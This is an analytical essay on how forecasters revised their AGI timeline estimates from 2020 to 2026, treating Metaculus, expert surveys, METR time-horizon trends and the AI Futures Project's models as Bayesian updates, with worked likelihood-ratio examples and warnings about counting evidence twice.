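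Nearly the same people took part both times, so a change of sample explains little of the revision. Only some of the reasons members gave for revising their forecasts were new evidence. They had spent time with the latest systems, seen what others built on them, and read that Microsoft was discussing a new investment in OpenAI. They had also thought longer about the arguments, and had come to rely less on Laplace's rule and on priors like Davidson's. Instead, they imagined AI progress year by year and considered what might interrupt it, such as a war over Taiwan. Epoch AI thought this change in method accounted for a large part of the revision. To the extent that it did, the ratio of 2.1 reflects the change in method rather than new evidence.

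For comparison, in August 2022, before ChatGPT, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%, from the 15% she gave in 2020. Unusually, she published the odds ratio herself, as about 3. Allowing for the two years that had passed raises it to about 3.3.

Cotra's most important reason for the revision was a lower bar for the milestone. In 2020 she had imagined AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems would soon be able to automate the rest. A forecaster who had used the lower bar from the start would have begun above 15% and revised the forecast by a smaller factor. Cotra also corrected her estimate of how much computing a dollar could buy in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. She ranked surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks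 as a less important reason.

| Forecast | Period | Milestone by | Before, corrected for time | After | Implied ratio | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, every task | Mid-2022 to October 2023 | 2047 | 35% | 50% | 1.9 | New sample, more venues |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Mid-2022 to October 2023 | 2116 | 33% | 50% | 2.0 | New sample, more venues |
| Metaculus | October 2022 to spring 2023 | October 2031 | 32% | 50% | 2.1 | Possibly new forecasters |
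| Samotsvety | September 2022 to January 2023 | Late 2042 | 32% | 50% | 2.1 | Less weight on historical priors |
| Cotra | Mid-2020 to August 2022 | 2036 | 14% | 35% | 3.3 | Lower bar for the milestone |

Most of the "before" figures are interpolated between published points, so small differences between the ratios are not meaningful. The forecasters' agreement on a factor of about 2 isn't strong confirmation, because they saw the same news and often read one another's work.

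### How surprising GPT-4 was

A ratio of 2 is justified only if the events of those months were twice as likely with an early milestone as with a late one.

ChatGPT showed little about what AI could do, because OpenAI had finished training the underlying model in early 2022 and developers could already use similar ones. It did show that a huge number of people wanted to use such a model, which matters for timelines because demand attracts the investment that pays for larger training runs. In August 2022 Cotra had been surprised that companies were not selling language models more vigorously, and ChatGPT gave her a reason to drop that doubt. But a popular chatbot was also quite likely if AGI is far away. If the chance of such a success by the end of 2023 was 60% with early AGI and 50% with late AGI, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 in favor of early AGI.

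GPT-4 was a more capable model, but how much it should change a forecast depends on how far its abilities exceeded what people should have expected. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of benchmark scores. For June 2022, the forecasters expected about 13% on the competition problems in MATH and 57% on the academic questions in MMLU. The best scores were 50% and 67.5%. A commenter on Cotra's revision noted that the record-setting models used fairly simple, mostly familiar methods and a great deal of computing.

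Anyone who had followed earlier language model results had good reason to expect something like GPT-4. GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU in September 2020, and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5% in March 2022. A straight line through those two points gives 83% for March 2023, and GPT-4 scored 86%. OpenAI also reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute GPT-4 used. Outsiders did not have that prediction, and a model's loss does not show which tasks it can do, but the result is consistent with scaling continuing as usual.

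Someone who extended the MMLU trend in 2022 would have thought GPT-4's score likely whether AGI was near or far, so for them the score had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The trend itself should already have moved their forecast. Someone who expected progress to stall had more reason to revise their forecast when GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave the eventual MMLU outcome 3.5 times the probability that superforecasters did, and the superforecasters expected AGI later. If the two groups stand in for early and late AGI, the likelihood ratio is 3.5, which is probably too high because the groups also differed in how much they knew about AI. For a forecaster who had not followed the trend, a ratio of 1.3 to 2 for GPT-4 seems reasonable. Multiplying that by 1.2 for ChatGPT gives about 1.6 to 2.4, so doubling the odds of early AGI was sensible for that forecaster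 but too much for someone who had already updated on the results of 2022.

### Publicity and slow reactions

One complaint about these revisions is that forecasters reacted to publicity. ChatGPT's release was the field's most publicised event in years but provided little new information about capability, and Samotsvety's members listed investment news among their reasons for revising. The AI Impacts surveys offer some support for this complaint. If researchers had learned that AI was more capable than they thought, they should have moved their forecasts for specific tasks as well as for human-level AI. On average, the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier, and 11 of them moved later. Most of the tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move, which explains part of the contrast with human-level AI. Even so, the forecast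 time remaining until machines could do every task fell by more than a third, from 38 years to 24.

Other answers in the same surveys count against the complaint that researchers were only absorbing the mood of the news. If they had been, they would probably have become more worried too, because two widely publicised open letters warned of dangers from AI in 2023. Yet the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster stayed at 5%, and the average probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Views about whether AI would set off an explosion of technological progress did not change. The Metaculus median had also fallen a long way, and Cotra had roughly tripled her odds, before ChatGPT was released.

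Publicity can also bring people real evidence. A researcher in another branch of AI who first tried a language model in December 2022 learned about several years of progress in an afternoon, so her update should have been larger than Cotra's for the same period.

The opposite complaint is that forecasters moved too little and too late, since published trends had already made the new capabilities predictable. GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first large jump on MATH all came in the six years before the 2022 survey, but researchers' odds rose by a factor of only 1.2. On 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in all three surveys, later respondents gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found the 2016 group's short-run forecasts astonishingly accurate, including one that AI would write high-school history essays by about 2023, but its assessment was much less favorable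 after taking the 2022 answers into account.

Researchers' descriptions of past progress also implied earlier dates than their direct forecasts. The survey asked what share of the progress needed for human-level performance their area had made since they started working in it. Extending that pace gives a median of 19 years to human level, without counting the acceleration that most of them reported. Their direct forecast for every task was 24 years.

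Later events also support this complaint. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. Three years later, AI was resolving many of the most-discussed open problems in mathematics, as djbinder's count showed. The survey's milestone required AI to work without further human input, so some of these results may not qualify, but the forecast now looks much too late.

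The criticism that people updated too slowly therefore seems better founded than the criticism that they overreacted. An update by a factor of 2 was about right for people who had not been paying attention, but many of them could have made it in mid-2022. Cotra described a pressure that may explain such delays. She was tempted to update slowly because a large revision would make her earlier forecast look less reasonable. She also felt pressure in the other direction, because most of her friends and colleagues already expected transformative AI soon and almost nobody criticised her for being too early.

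### The forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The Metaculus median had been falling, but by October 2025 it had moved later, from April 2030 to October 2033, with about 1,800 forecasters. The early-2025 forecast gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, so eight months without AGI should alone have delayed the median by more than a year. The rest of the shift implies a ratio of about 0.76 against AGI by October 2033. The median for the separate question about "weakly general" AI has moved less. It was 2028 in October 2022, 2026 after GPT-4 and August 2027 in October 2025.

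The AI Impacts results appeared in a journal in October 2025, with the forecast dates from 2023 unchanged. The article still cited Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast, for which Epoch AI had calculated a median of 2043. Neither forecast reflects the reasoning models that appeared from 2024 onwards.

A newer project may solve the problem of changing samples. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AGI timelines and repeated a question from the panel's first survey, in summer 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. When the same panelists answer a question twice, researchers can use the two answers to calculate a likelihood ratio for each person.

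## Timeline models refitted to each new measurement

Some forecasters start from a measured trend in what AI can do, rather than from survey opinions, and extend it to a level that they equate with the milestone. Each newly tested AI adds a data point, so they can refit the trend several times a year. They have most often used the trend in METR's "time horizon", which measures how long a task AI can complete.

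### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as recognising which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. They estimated the remaining lengths themselves. Each AI then tried every task about eight times.

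AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline:

> P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the AI's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A curve through those two points has a β of about 0.8. It gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of succeeding at an eight-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about half a minute.

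These are hours of human work, and an AI usually finishes much faster. A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks with very different results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the doubling time since mid-2024 lower, at four months.

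By then the best AI systems could solve nearly all of the tasks, leaving too few failures to show where their success rates dropped to 50%. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and in November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. On the new set, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a horizon of about a work week and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

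### From a doubling time to a date

To extrapolate the trend, a forecaster needs the present horizon, the horizon that the milestone requires and the doubling time:

> months remaining = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

Kokotajlo, for example, forecasts when there will be an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. The best measured 80% horizon that month was 1.5 hours. A work year is about 2,000 hours, so a one-year horizon was 10.4 doublings away and a three-year horizon was 12.0.

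| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | October 2031 | April 2030 |
| One year | January 2031 | October 2029 |

The two changes together bring the date forward by two years, mostly because of the faster doubling. A one-month change in the doubling time moves the date by ten to twelve months, because the forecaster multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings left. A tenfold error in the required horizon moves the date by only 13 months if the doubling time is four months.

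Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier than the table's because his model allows the trend to speed up, partly as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues named their April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, after the year they considered most likely for AGI, though their median dates were later. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

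In December 2025 the group replaced the model behind the scenario. With the new model, it forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than with the old one, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

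| Revision | New data | Changed parameters | Changed model or definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025: coding automation 3–5 years later | Not separated out | Smaller speed-up from partial automation | New combined model |
| April 2026: Kokotajlo's automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 | Horizons of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Shorter doubling time; lower required horizon | METR's enlarged task set |
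| August 2026: Kokotajlo's automated coder to November 2027 | Staff surveys; company revenue | Present productivity gain and its growth | Two new methods; forecasts now assume no deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026: superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic | Kept as they were in the filtered model | Simulations filtered to match the estimate; several simpler extrapolations |

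In the April revision, only the newly measured horizons are new data, so only they can have a likelihood ratio in the strict sense. The shorter doubling time partly reflects those horizons, along with METR's new task set and a reanalysis of old data. Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo, which is evidence of a sort, but he responded by lowering the horizon he thinks the milestone requires. Readers cannot tell from the published medians how much each change contributed.

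### Productivity and revenue instead of task length

By August 2026 the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, pointed out that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it), and gave uplift the most weight.

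In their simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20:

> log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 4.25 doublings
>
> 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months, or May 2028

The target is easier to justify than a required horizon, but the starting value is harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 to September 2027.

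METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids self-reports. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because the pilot compares one AI with another, it is better at measuring how much uplift has grown than how large it is.

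All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which the group found encouraging. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the parameters and the same AI systems drove all three trends.

The group now also assumes in its forecasts that progress will be as fast as technically feasible, which rules out delays from government action. Kokotajlo's published percentiles imply about a 60% chance of an automated coder by mid 2028, up from 50% in April. The odds rose by a factor of 1.5, but some of that increase may come from the new assumption.

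### Conditioning on faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had had less than a 4% chance.

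A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, because progress also depends on computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers' work about tenfold.

The group kept its model and discarded simulated futures that did not match the new estimate. This is Bayes's rule carried out by counting. Suppose, with invented figures, that 250 of 1,000 simulated futures contain a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and that 32 of those also show the speed-up. Of the other 750, only 8 show it. Filtering leaves 40 futures, 32 of them with early arrival, so the probability rises from 25% to 80%:

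> likelihood ratio = (32/250) / (8/750) = 12

In this example the answer depends on 40 unusual futures out of 1,000, and the observation is also evidence against the model itself. If a rival model had given the speed-up a 20% chance, the observation would multiply that model's odds relative to this one by at least five. Lifland and colleagues looked for what their model had got wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

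The filtered model's median date for a superhuman AI researcher, meaning one that makes even the best human researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. Adding an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up for May 2026 made the date later because it implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

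The estimate they conditioned on is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pace had risen 1.9-fold on the capability index behind the estimate, but the rise was only 1.4-fold when METR included all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can update only on METR's judgement, so their likelihood ratio should depend on how often METR would reach this conclusion if that conclusion were false.

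The ratio also depends on the claim. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards, because shortages of computing power could still slow progress.

### Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has several times published his probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by a particular date. His revisions are easier to interpret because the milestone and deadline stayed the same.

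| Deadline | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | about 26% |
| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% | not given |

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) revises a forecast that had allowed for the possibility of AI reaching an eight-hour horizon by then through much larger training runs. GPT-5 reached just over two hours. The odds of automation by 2029 fell to 0.53 times their previous value. The missing jump alone would justify that change if the jump had been judged about 52% likely given automation by 2029 and, for example, 10% likely otherwise (0.48/0.90 = 0.53). The odds for 2033 fell only to 0.82 times their previous value, because steady progress was still consistent with a later date.

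He reversed direction in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had beaten his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 did so again. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, provided that the AI could cheaply check its own work. His odds for 2029 doubled, and the two revisions multiply to

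> 0.53 × 2.0 = 1.05

After a year of news, his forecast was almost the same as when he started. Allowing for the time that had passed without automation would raise the result only slightly.

Some of the change came from reflection. He had first put the new probability just below 30%, which would make the second ratio about 2.4. He then gave 26% for full automation and kept 30% for an easier milestone. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he corrected an earlier description of his own views and called those views unstable.

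### Reversals and noisy evidence

A reversal does not by itself show overreaction. Greenblatt's two moves total 0.022 on Augenblick and Rabin's measure of movement, while a rational forecaster who starts at 25% expects a total of 0.19 by the time the question resolves. A reversal that someone could have predicted from information available at the time would be a better sign of overreaction.

In August 2025 Greenblatt calculated that AI time horizons had doubled every 135 days that year, but he expected a doubling time of 170 days from then on because the faster pace might reflect a single jump with o3. He later put the doubling time for 2025 at about 3.5 months. A commenter had asked whether he was updating too much on one release. Still, his caution about a few months of unusually fast growth was reasonable, since the data did not yet rule out a one-off jump.

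Short runs of data can make a refitted forecast swing widely. If the horizon appears to grow fourfold in eight months, the estimated doubling time is four months. But if the last measurement was twice the true value, the horizon only doubled, and the doubling time was eight months. With ten doublings left, that one error moves the date by 40 months. A forecaster can reduce these swings by giving the longer trend some weight, but will then react later when the pace does change.

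Kokotajlo's forecast dates also moved later and then earlier, but measurement noise explains less of this. Much of the shift to later dates in December 2025 came from a new forecasting model. His forecasts are also for different milestones, namely an intelligence explosion, an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people overreacted to METR's November estimate, while others were making updates they should have made months earlier. Some people also updated late after GPT-4. Anyone who already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their internal pace should have learned little from METR's finding.

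### Objections to the trend

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the logistic formula does not use release dates. It therefore cannot determine how quickly horizons grow from one year to the next. *How to game the METR plot* objects to the choice of this curve, arguing that it makes steady exponential growth almost inevitable because an AI that solves one more task automatically lands near the line.

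Their own reanalysis, on a larger set of 228 tasks, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30, so progress through that range looks more impressive than it was. They do not dispute the exponential growth overall. The faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027* has been less accurate. It predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but the best result the following April was 1.5 hours.

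The measurements also depend on few tasks. In 2025 the leading AI systems had horizons of one to four hours, and only 14 tasks fell in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so developers could raise their scores by training on similar work, even unintentionally. Defenders reply that the trend covers six years and appears in other data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, and the public data are not enough to check this.

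The most important objection is that real work differs from the test tasks. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI performed as the contractors' times predicted. An eight-hour horizon might therefore correspond to half an hour to an hour and a half of work for an experienced employee. If that gap stays constant and the horizon doubles every four months, the forecast date is 9 to 17 months later. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, which supports treating the gap as constant.

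Newer evidence makes this less certain. Greenblatt had expected horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thinks they are about 20 times as long. He thinks horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies are a half or a third as long as on METR's, and this gap does not seem to be growing quickly.

Work that depends on judgement may not have a trend to extend yet. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Forecasters can't calculate a growth rate from a score of zero, so they have to use their own judgement to estimate the remaining delay. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated that full automation of research engineering would come about two years after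 AI could reliably complete month-long benchmark tasks, and that the rest of AI research would take another three to eighteen months to automate.

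## Evidence counted twice, in the prior and in the update

New evidence about AI often overlaps with the data behind a forecaster's prior. If the prior already reflects evidence A, the likelihood ratio for new evidence B has to be worked out with A taken as known:

> posterior odds = prior odds × P(B | A, claim true) / P(B | A, claim false)

Suppose a forecaster imagines 1,000 equally likely futures, and AGI arrives by 2040 in 200 of them. The invented figures below show how many of those futures include a record training run, a record benchmark score, or both next year.

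| Event next year | AGI by 2040 (200 futures) | No AGI by 2040 (800 futures) |
|---|---|---|
| Record training run | 120 | 240 |
| Record benchmark score | 120 | 240 |
| Both | 108 | 192 |

Each event happens in 60% of the futures with AGI and 30% of the others, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own. If both happen and she doubles her odds twice, she goes from 20% to 50%. But AGI arrives in only 108 of the 300 futures that contain both events, which is 36%.

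The training run alone should raise her probability to 33%. Larger runs usually produce higher scores, so once she knows about the run, she should expect a record score in 90% of the futures with AGI and 80% of the others. The likelihood ratio for a record score is then only 1.125. A disappointing score would change her probability much more, returning it to 20%, because AGI arrives in only 12 of the 60 futures with a record run and no record score.

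### How much of AI's growth was news

Davidson dealt with this problem when he counted research effort instead of calendar years. AI research has grown by about 11% a year, but research fields usually grow, and the success rates behind his first-trial probability already reflect that, so only the difference from normal growth is new evidence. He says the ideal baseline would be the average growth of the fields that informed that probability, but he used 4.3%, the average for US research as a whole, and also tried 8.6%, which is at the high end for individual fields.

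The table gives the probability of AGI by 2036 for each assumption. The calendar-year forecast, which ignores the growth of AI research, is 4.2%.

| Yearly growth of AI research | Typical field grows 4.3% | Typical field grows 8.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 11% | 7.6% |

AI's 11% growth doubles the odds in the calendar-year forecast if a typical field grows by 4.3%, but multiplies them by only 1.2 if a typical field grows by 8.6%. Growth of 7% would raise the forecast under the first assumption and lower it under the second. A forecaster who counted nearly all of AI's growth as new evidence, by assuming that a typical field grows by 1% a year, would forecast about 15%.

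A figure above 4.3% is defensible. Davidson points out that large fields dominate the national average, which could come from a few big fields growing by 1% and many small ones growing by 8%. The technologies on his list of successes may also have come from fields that attracted researchers unusually quickly. If so, more of AI's growth was already in the reference class, and 8% is too high.

### Two warnings about Davidson's inputs

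Davidson warns that someone may have chosen a calendar-year prior with rapid growth already in mind. Suppose a forecaster would give a typical field a first-trial probability of 1/300 but gives AI 1/150 because she knows the field is growing rapidly. Her calendar-year forecast for 2036 is 7%. If she then switches to researcher-years, she counts the growth again and her forecast rises to about 11%, although counting it once would have given 8%. Davidson advises such forecasters to put more weight on the calendar-year rule. Going back to 1/300 before switching seems cleaner.

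He also warns against giving an update rule a low initial weight because it made AGI likely by 2020, since the calculation already shifts weight away from such rules. In one of his illustrations, one rule gives AGI by 2020 an 80% chance and another gives it 1%. If they start with equal weight, the fact that AGI was not built by 2020 cuts the first rule's weight to 17%. A forecaster who had started it at 17% because it was too optimistic about 2020 would end up giving it 4%.

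Davidson found a milder version of this problem in his own method. He had chosen the number of virtual successes, which controls how fast the model learns from failure, partly by checking whether the resulting updates looked reasonable. But spreading weight over several first-trial probabilities makes the model learn faster from the same failures. With half a virtual success, a century without AGI lowers the yearly chance of AGI from 1/300 to 1/500. If the forecaster splits the weight equally between 1/200 and 1/600, which also average 1/300, the yearly chance falls to about 1/550. Raising the number of virtual successes from 0.5 to 0.65 restores the original update, so the error is small.

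Work done before 1956 can cause a larger double count. In one version, Davidson counts the seven millennia before 1956 as 139 modern years of failure. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, this gives a forecast of about 5%, the same as starting in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/239. Someone who lowered the first-trial probability to 1/239 because of those early failures, and also moved the start date back, would count the failures twice and get 3.5%.

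### Economic growth and AI

The historical trend behind Roodman's growth model already includes the effects of farming, steam power and computers. A forecaster who extends that trend assumes that some further technology will have a similar effect. If she then raises her forecast because AI could be that technology, she counts its effect twice.

Take someone who gives explosive growth by 2100 a 50% chance, roughly the result of Davidson's adjusted version of the model. Suppose she also accepts his estimates that explosive growth has a 60% chance if AI can replace human workers and a 2% chance if it cannot. These numbers are consistent only if she already gives such AI an 83% chance of arriving:

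> 0.83 × 60% + 0.17 × 2% = 50%

If she becomes certain that the AI will arrive, her forecast should rise to 60%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Davidson gave the AI only a 45% chance of arriving, so the same news would multiply the odds of his 28% forecast by about 3.8. If she used his ratio, her forecast would rise to 79%.

Forecasts of AGI and of growth can also support each other in a circle. Davidson mentions models by Ronald Lee, Michael Kremer and Roodman, which predict faster growth this century, as evidence that might raise his AGI prior. He also uses that prior, with a weight of 15%, in his forecast of explosive growth. His calculation avoids the circle because he did not include the growth models in the published prior. A reader who adds them and then recalculates the growth forecast would be using predictions of faster growth as evidence for faster growth. The three models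 should also count as much less than three separate pieces of evidence, because they all draw on the same long history of accelerating growth.

### Capability trends and computing power

The trend in METR's time horizon already includes the effect of larger training runs. A forecaster who extends the trend and then moves her date earlier because companies are still buying more chips counts the growth in compute twice, unless she expects compute to grow faster than it did over the period METR measured.

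A slowdown may be more likely, from about fivefold growth a year to 3.6-fold, if developers stop lengthening their training runs. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each doubling of the horizon requires the same percentage increase in compute and nothing else matters. A doubling time of four months would then become

> 4 × log(5) / log(3.6) = 5.0 months

With ten doublings left, the milestone would arrive ten months later. The real delay should be shorter because better algorithms also lengthen the horizon, but the adjustment still goes in the opposite direction from hers.

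AI's contribution to research can also be counted twice. If AI already helps engineers work faster, the recent trend includes that speed-up, so a model should add only the speed-up still to come. This is difficult in practice because estimates of the current speed-up vary widely.

### Risk estimates that reappear

The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was then 3%.

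Hadshar later compared the tournament's forecasts with other estimates, including Carlsmith's 5%, another 5% from a survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and 5.8% inferred from numbers published by the philanthropic Future Fund. The tournament's experts had seen 5% four times in their background material, so their 3% may not be independent support for a risk of around 5%.

For example, suppose a reader starts at 1% and treats each independent estimate of 5% as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Four such estimates would raise her probability to 4.9%. If three of the four forecasters had copied the first, her probability should rise only to 1.5%.

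Superforecasters saw the same list and their median was 0.38%, so the list did not determine everyone's answer. The five experts in the top fifth at predicting other people's forecasts had a median of 0.24%. The list may also have held some forecasts down. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others took Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure as the pessimists' position and did not want to go higher. Among members of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds and showed different example probabilities. Presentation probably affected the experts much less, since they had presumably thought about the question before.

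The same few forecasters appear elsewhere too. *Existential risk from AI survey results* compares one survey's answers with estimates by Carlsmith, Ord, Garfinkel, Grace and colleagues, and several others, and warns that most of the definitions differ. Many of these people also read one another's work before publication. In his AGI report, Davidson thanks Carlsmith, Cotra, Garfinkel, Grace, MacAskill, Ord and Roodman for reviews or comments. Their feedback probably improved the report, but it also makes any agreement between these forecasters less informative.

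### News dismissed as already included

A forecaster who worries too much about double counting may ignore evidence that really is new. She might say she always expected AI to improve and leave her forecast unchanged after every result, even when AI improves much faster than she expected.

The tournament shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone is making this mistake. Karger and colleagues found that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially moved the other group's views in four months of discussion. That would be reasonable if everyone had already taken the arguments into account, but at least some of the arguments were new to someone. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, recalled a participant who was mystified by how an AI could understand causality. After McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods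 for causal reasoning, the participant began to think the problem might be solvable.

A forecaster can check for both mistakes by listing and dating the data behind her prior and working out how likely the new observation was under that prior.

Davidson published such a list. It excludes what AI systems can do, so a sceptic cannot dismiss AI's recent results in mathematics as already counted in Davidson's 8%.

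Tournament participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. ChatGPT came out a month later, so it is new evidence for anyone who starts from those forecasts. Google's Minerva model, which reached 50% on the MATH benchmark in June 2022, is not new evidence, because participants had already cited it in their written reasoning. Publication dates can be misleading here. For example, the AI Impacts survey answers are from 2023, but a journal published them in 2025.

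If the observation is more recent than the data, the last step is to ask how probable it was under the prior. This sets a limit on the update:

> P(claim | observation) ≤ P(claim) / P(observation)

The limit holds because the futures in which the claim and the observation are both true cannot outnumber those in which the claim is true. In the opening example, once the forecaster knew about the record training run, she should have given a record score an 83% chance (300 of the 360 remaining futures). The score could multiply her probability of AGI by at most 1.2, from 33% to 40%. Her probability actually rose to 36%.

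By contrast, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Under the limit, the medal could multiply the probability of another claim by more than 40 for a forecaster who shared that estimate, so she cannot reasonably say her prior already included it. The correct update could still be small. If the medal was equally unlikely whether AGI was close or far away, its likelihood ratio is 1, and she has learned only that she misjudged progress on the Olympiad.

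This step works best if the forecaster wrote down a probability beforehand, because results often seem more predictable in hindsight. If she did not, she can start from other people's recorded forecasts, such as those scored in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and ask whether she would have disagreed with them at the time.
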